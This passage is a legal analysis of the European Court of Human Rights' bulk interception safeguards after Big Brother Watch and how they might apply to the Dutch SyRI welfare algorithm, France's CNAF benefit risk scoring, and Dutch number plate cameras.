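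The Grand Chamber acknowledged that it had only limited information. It reasoned that states face terrorism, trafficking and cyberattacks from networks that know how to avoid detection, and that states legitimately need to keep their methods secret. Duroy and Scheinin mention two defenders of procedural review in general, Thomas Kleinlein and Robert Spano, who later presided over the Grand Chamber in this case. Both see such review as reflecting judicial restraint and national authorities' primary responsibility for protecting rights.

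The practical case for this approach in intelligence matters is that the British Commissioner and tribunal could examine secret files that the Strasbourg judges never saw, so they were better placed to decide whether a particular operation was worthwhile. But they need a standard to apply. The three concurring judges pointed out that prior authorisation offers little protection if the grounds for approval are vague. They also doubted that a colleague within the same agency could check a strong selector impartially, and wanted a judge to do it. Privacy International, one of the applicants, likewise regretted that individual suspicion was no longer required.

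The critics are therefore largely right about the need for bulk interception. None of the three fundamental deficiencies concerned whether the system produced enough useful intelligence to justify the intrusion, and Britain could fix all of them by adding approvals.

Another objection concerns the global assessment, under which strong safeguards can compensate for weak ones. The Grand Chamber said that a state may authorise bulk interception on relatively wide grounds if the rest of the system makes up for it. The concurring judges replied that a state lacking any minimum safeguard should automatically be found in violation of Article 8. Pinto de Albuquerque feared that zealous secret services would exploit the flexibility.

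The Court has so far set some limits on such trade-offs. It rated Britain's supervision highly but still found a violation, partly because interception lacked independent authorisation. In the companion judgment of the same day, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the country did require prior authorisation of categories of selectors. The Court still found a violation because Sweden lacked a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require officials to consider privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and had no effective review afterwards. Since each country had several defects, the two judgments do not settle whether a single missing safeguard would be enough for a violation.

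The safeguards also have a gap where states obtain material from their allies. Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of a message between two Londoners that travels through the United States. If GCHQ intercepts it on the way out, an independent body must have authorised the operation, but this requirement does not apply if the NSA takes the message from the other end of the cable and gives GCHQ a copy. The five dissenting judges saw no good reason for the difference. In a 2021 post for Strasbourg Observers, Eliza Watt argued more generally that the judgment helps to create separate legal standards for domestic and foreign surveillance.

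### Later judgments and changes in Britain

The Court has since extended its surveillance safeguards beyond cable interception to covert agents. *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (February 2026) concerned rules that let the security service place agents inside companies, associations and professions. Vassileva (2026) explains that the Court relied mainly on its case law on targeted surveillance, in particular *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) and *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022). The Bulgarian rules set no time limit, required no approval from outside the service and did not regulate the information that agents collected. The government suggested that people could sue the agents, but the judges found "a level of unreality" in this because nobody had a lawful way of learning that an agent was there.

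*Surveillance measures*, a case-law guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, includes several 2025 judgments about surveillance of particular people. In February the Court found violations by Georgia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian case, according to ASIL, involved phone taps and covert filming of officials accused of corruption, and taps on their lawyer, without any documented authorisation or justification. In November the Court ruled against Armenia, whose security services had collected personal information about a man and used it to threaten him. According to the guide, national courts must still check for reasonable suspicion before they authorise covert surveillance of an individual, so the relaxation of that requirement in *Big Brother Watch* has not spread to ordinary targeted surveillance.

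Two judgments from 2024 were stricter about data on whole populations. *Škoberne v. Slovenia* concerned a requirement that telephone companies retain the communications data of all their users. The Court required safeguards comparable to those for secret surveillance, and said it would examine the fair balance more strictly because the retention affected everyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, it held that a law giving security services direct remote access to internet communications impaired the essence of the right to private life. Duroy and Scheinin welcome this as a limit that procedural safeguards cannot override, but worry that the Court may apply it only to countries it distrusts.

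Britain lost again in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), brought by an IT professional and a security researcher who lived abroad. The government argued that they were outside its jurisdiction. Computer Weekly's *GCHQ breached privacy rights of IT professional and security researcher* reports that the Court compared interception in Britain to a search of someone's British home while they were away, which would plainly fall within British jurisdiction. This point matters because bulk interception is aimed largely at foreigners. The Court then found a violation, relying on *Big Brother Watch*.

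Before the Grand Chamber ruled, the UK had replaced the 2000 Act with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which the judges did not review. A minister still issues bulk interception warrants, but a Judicial Commissioner must now approve them. The Act also requires the supervising commissioner to consider whether to tell people about serious errors that affected them. Pinto de Albuquerque warned that a "double lock" of minister and judge is adequate only if the judge assesses necessity and proportionality afresh, rather than only asking whether the minister acted reasonably.

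## Applying the interception safeguards to welfare algorithms and other automated state systems

The Grand Chamber wrote its end-to-end safeguards for bulk interception, so applying them to a welfare algorithm requires an argument by analogy. When the Hague District Court reviewed SyRI in February 2020, it said that the existing case law on bulk interception could not serve as one-to-one guidance. That leaves room to borrow a principle without adopting the whole list of safeguards. The court did not have the final list, because the Grand Chamber decided *Big Brother Watch* later.

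The Strasbourg Court has moved slightly beyond interception. In *Škoberne* it required comparable safeguards where telephone companies retain users' communications data. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closer to a welfare algorithm because it involved software that singles people out. Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify a man who had travelled on the underground with a cardboard figure of a detained protester. The Court found a violation and called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live facial recognition. But it did not apply the eight criteria from *Big Brother Watch* one by one or decide how much independent approval such a system needs.

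Privacy First, one of the SyRI claimants, has since argued before The Hague Court of Appeal that the interception safeguards apply to police cameras that record number plates (*Pleitnota*, 2026).

### SyRI and the four stages

| Stage | Bulk interception | SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The agency captures traffic from a bearer and retains it for a while | Public bodies supply their files, and the Inlichtingenbureau merges and codes them |
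| Automated selection | Software applies the selectors | Software compares the coded records with the risk model |
| Examination | An analyst reads the selected communications | The inspectorate's analysis unit examines the decoded hits |
| Use and storage | The agency stores the material, reports on it or shares it | The minister sends out risk reports and keeps them in a register |

Bulk interception and SyRI follow much the same steps. The state gathers data on many people who are of no interest to it, uses software to narrow them down, and has officials examine those who remain. In both systems, the intrusion grows with each step. Under SyRI, a person whose coded record scores below the cut-off loses less privacy than one whose tax, housing and debt records an inspector reads by name.

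The interception safeguards fit welfare algorithms least well at the collection stage. SyRI's collection was less intrusive in one respect, because it combined records that public bodies already held, whereas GCHQ took private messages that it would otherwise never have seen. But people who need a benefit cannot withhold their housing or income details, although they can choose what to write in an email.

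### SyRI against the eight criteria

The marks below are an illustration and do not come from any court. They rest on the facts in the Dutch judgment alone.

| What the law must define | Facts about SyRI | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for authorisation | The Act named fraud with benefits and taxes, and breaches of labour law | Met |
| 2. Circumstances in which the state may use a person's data | The decree listed 17 broad categories of data; the Government Gazette announced each project | Partly met |
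| 3. Authorisation procedure | The minister decided, on the advice of a group of interested agencies | Not met |
| 4. Selection, examination and use | Records stayed coded until a hit, but the model and the method of final selection were secret | Not met |
| 5. Passing material to others | The Act named the recipients and bound them to confidentiality | Met |
| 6. Duration, storage and deletion | Fixed periods of four weeks and two years, with an official report of each destruction | Met |
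| 7. Independent supervision | The data protection authority monitored compliance | Met on paper |
| 8. Independent review afterwards | People could consult the register on request, but nobody told them they were in it | Partly met |

SyRI had good safeguards for what happened to data at the end of the process, but poor ones for how a project began and whom it selected. The British regime had much the same weakness, and the Grand Chamber held that good supervision could not make up for it, so SyRI would probably have failed under *Big Brother Watch* too.

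Both courts objected that no independent body reviewed the processing before it began. In each country a minister approved it. A steering group advised the Dutch minister, but its chair came from the same ministry, and its members included the police and prosecutors, who could later request risk reports. The Dutch judges were worried about combining many files, and the Grand Chamber about the abuse of a secret power. Because the courts found the same gap for different reasons, independent approval has the best claim of any safeguard to apply outside interception.

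SyRI was stricter than the British system in one way, since each request had to specify the indicators and the risk model, while British warrant applications did not even mention categories of selectors. The Dutch government feared that linking files without indicators and a risk model could become a fishing expedition. If an independent body had decided on requests instead of the Dutch minister, it would have had much of the information it needed. But it would have had little choice of risk model, because the inspectorate had validated only one, for searches of neighbourhoods.

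Review after the fact was weaker in the Netherlands than in Britain, where the Investigatory Powers Tribunal would have heard claims from people like the two writers whom the Dutch court turned away.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An intelligence agency keeps its selectors secret because organised opponents who knew them would change their addresses. The Dutch State defended SyRI's secrecy on similar grounds, but the argument is weaker for benefit fraud because claimants cannot change some of the indicators. A claimant who knows that low water use attracts attention can leave a tap running, but learning that an earlier fine or a registered vehicle adds to a risk score does not let anyone remove it from the files.

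Under *Big Brother Watch*, selectors can stay secret from the public as long as independent bodies can inspect them. The SyRI court did not rule out secrecy either, but it required safeguards to compensate. A welfare agency that copied the interception safeguards could keep its indicators secret without first showing that publication would do any harm, even though it would have no national security reason for secrecy.

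A strong selector, such as an email address, retrieves messages for an analyst to interpret, whereas a risk model produces a new claim that a person is more likely than others to have broken the rules. If the claim is wrong, that person may have to satisfy an official who can stop their income. GCHQ's complex queries differ less from risk models because they also made predictions, but none of the eight criteria concerns the accuracy of those predictions.

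The eight criteria have a large gap: they do not require a model to find fraud better than a random draw would. Suppose a project screens 10,000 households, of which 3% commit fraud. Its model flags 500 households, and investigators find fraud in 15 of them, which is also 3%. The project could still meet all eight criteria if an independent body approved the types of indicator, officials recorded their reasons and everyone deleted the files on time.

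A strict authorising body could find that a model with no predictive value cannot be necessary, since *Big Brother Watch* requires an assessment of necessity at every stage. But the body would need results to know whether the model had predictive value, and the criteria do not oblige an agency to collect any. SyRI's own rules were better on this point because they required the minister to evaluate the model using feedback on risk reports.

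The interception criteria also do not cover discrimination. A selector for an armed group's email addresses raises few questions of equal treatment, but a benefits model raises more because it almost has to use facts about income, family and housing.

### The French family benefits algorithm

A French case raises these issues. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the national family benefits agency, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from data on over 32 million people, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026). CNAF uses the scores to choose whose files to check. In October 2024, La Quadrature and 14 other organisations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more have since joined them. Their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, challenges the CNAF director's implicit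 refusal to end the scoring.

CNAF had long refused to release the code in use, but on 15 January 2026 it published the version it had introduced that month. One formula scores the months for which the agency pre-filled people's income declarations, another scores the other months, and the program then weights the two results. Each fact about a household has an odds ratio, which raises the risk score if it is above 1 and lowers it if it is below 1.

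La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' brief of 30 January, lists many of CNAF's ratios. In the formula for pre-filled months, the ratio is 2.9 for average benefits above €1,400 a month and 0.4 for an income of twice the minimum wage. For a hypothetical household with an estimated risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplying the odds by 2.9 gives a risk of about 24%, and multiplying them by 0.4 gives about 4%.

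No outsider could have made that calculation for SyRI. CNAF has kept using the model since it published the weights, which counts against the claim that fraud detection depends on secrecy. But the agency was still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days after publication. At the end of January, the claimants still had no list of the variables in the 2018 model, which was in use when CNAF refused their request.

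The claimants also obtained an October 2025 study by CNAF's statistics department. It compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all recipients, for both the 2018 model and its successor. Single parents, especially women, were over-represented in the top group, as were unemployed people, low-income households and people from outside the EU. CNAF disputes that its own study is reliable or significant. It adds that the scoring tends by design to reach poorer households more than richer ones, but targets those with no income less.

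CNAF made 254,158 score-based checks in 2021, covering about 1.9% of households. La Quadrature du Net argues from this that nearly everyone checked has a score in the top 5%, so the groups over-represented in that 5% must also be over-represented among those checked. That is likely, but it does not settle whether the difference is unlawful, because people whose income changes every month may also make more mistakes in their declarations. CNAF would have to show that higher scores correspond closely enough to such mistakes to justify the unequal burden.

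The claimants also allege direct discrimination, since French law prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds such as family situation and economic vulnerability. The agency replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that using a child's age to calculate a payment does not disadvantage anyone, whereas using it to decide whom to investigate does. Their argument is strong where the weight the algorithm gives to such a fact has no good statistical support, but weaker where that weight predicts real errors.

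Independent approval would not have prevented this dispute. The French data protection authority, CNIL, authorised the processing in March 2010, long before CNAF built the current model. Initial approval offers little protection if the agency can later replace the indicators and weights without seeking approval again.

Most of the legal argument concerns EU law. The January brief relies on the GDPR, on EU equality directives as French law applies them, and on the equality provisions of the EU Charter. The only Convention article it cites is Article 14, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. The claimants maintain their earlier arguments, but they could win on the grounds in this brief without a ruling on Article 8. Even their objection that the scoring is disproportionate rests on the GDPR. They say the agency must prove that its algorithm works better than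 other ways of choosing files.

The claimants' main GDPR argument concerns when a risk score amounts to a prohibited automated decision, a question the SyRI court left open. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's probability score can itself be a decision. CNAF says that its staff do not see the scores and that only the later opening of a check could count as a decision. But staff receive the files in order of score and check the top 1% almost without exception. The claimants add that if the scores did not affect who is checked, CNAF could not call them necessary.

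The minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee record a similar concern (CNAF, 2025). According to the minutes, there is a "real risk" that a court will treat the process as automated if the score is decisive, even when a person is involved. The minutes also record that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid.

La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would matter in every member state. The group expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December.

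### Dutch number plate cameras

The analogy with interception is stronger for the cameras in Privacy First's appeal. Under Article 126jj of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure, the police use them to photograph passing vehicles and keep the data for four weeks in case investigators need it. In 2020, 919 cameras recorded about 5 million passages a day, which would put about 140 million records in the database at any time. By the second quarter of 2026, the cameras covered at least 1,176 locations.

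As with bulk interception, the state collects data on everyone who passes, searches it later and examines only a small part. The system retrieves records and does not score drivers, so the objections about risk models mostly do not apply. However, Privacy First claims that prosecutors' orders are sometimes so broad that the searches resemble data mining. The State says the law does not allow data mining.

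The State argues that the interception safeguards should not apply because the Strasbourg Court decides cases and does not lay down general rules, a number plate is not a communication, four weeks is far shorter than the two years in *Big Brother Watch*, and the cameras are not secret. Privacy First replies that the indiscriminate, preventive collection of data is what matters. It points out that the Grand Chamber relied on *S. and Marper*, which concerned DNA and fingerprints, when it explained why storing data is an interference.

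Privacy First is more persuasive than the State on the type of data, because a month of journeys can reveal where somebody works, worships or sees a doctor. The short retention period should still count in the State's favour when judges weigh how serious the intrusion is. Secrecy is the hardest point, because the police publish the locations of mobile cameras only afterwards, but most drivers know that cameras exist and an organisation can challenge the law in open court. Privacy First answers that drivers cannot supervise what happens to their data, even if they know about the cameras. That is also true of most government databases, so accepting this argument would extend the interception safeguards to a great many of them.

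Of the safeguards, Privacy First most wants independent approval of where cameras go, which would correspond to the approval of bearers in *Big Brother Watch*. At present, a busy road can be reason enough for a camera. The rules require the State to give reasons in its camera plan, but Privacy First says the minister decided to leave them out.

At the search stage, EU law would help the claimant more than the interception case law. A number plate works like a strong selector, for which *Big Brother Watch* requires only approval within the agency, so a prosecutor's order might well be enough under that judgment. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), however, the EU Court of Justice held that a prosecutor is not independent enough to approve access to retained communications data. The lower court had held that this line of cases did not apply, but the Dutch data protection authority considers it relevant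 to number plates and has recommended prior approval by an investigating judge or an independent administrative authority.

Borrowing from *Big Brother Watch* could even hurt Privacy First on whether the cameras are necessary, since the Grand Chamber required little proof that bulk interception works. The State says it cannot properly quantify the cameras' contribution, and relies on examples and a study by the WODC, a Dutch research centre. In one round of that study, the police themselves proposed six of the 14 cases. The lower court accepted that the cameras were necessary and called the intrusion relatively limited. *S. and Marper*, which also concerned ordinary policing, is a better guide here because the judges examined what the government's figures proved.

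In its appeal, Privacy First also cites the SyRI judgment to show that a court may review a statute fully against Article 8. It asks the judges to identify the breaches and to prohibit the collection and use of the data until the State has remedied them. It no longer asks them to declare Article 126jj non-binding, as the Hague court did with the SyRI legislation. The court heard the case on 9 July 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

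Such an order would let the judges deal with failures in practice as well as gaps in the law, both of which the global assessment in *Big Brother Watch* covers. The clearest example of a failure in practice concerns the record of who searches the database. The accounting firm KPMG found in its audits for every year from 2021 to 2025 that the police did not actively monitor this record, although the State had told the lower court in 2023 that they did. An intruder could therefore have looked up a driver's movements without the police noticing.
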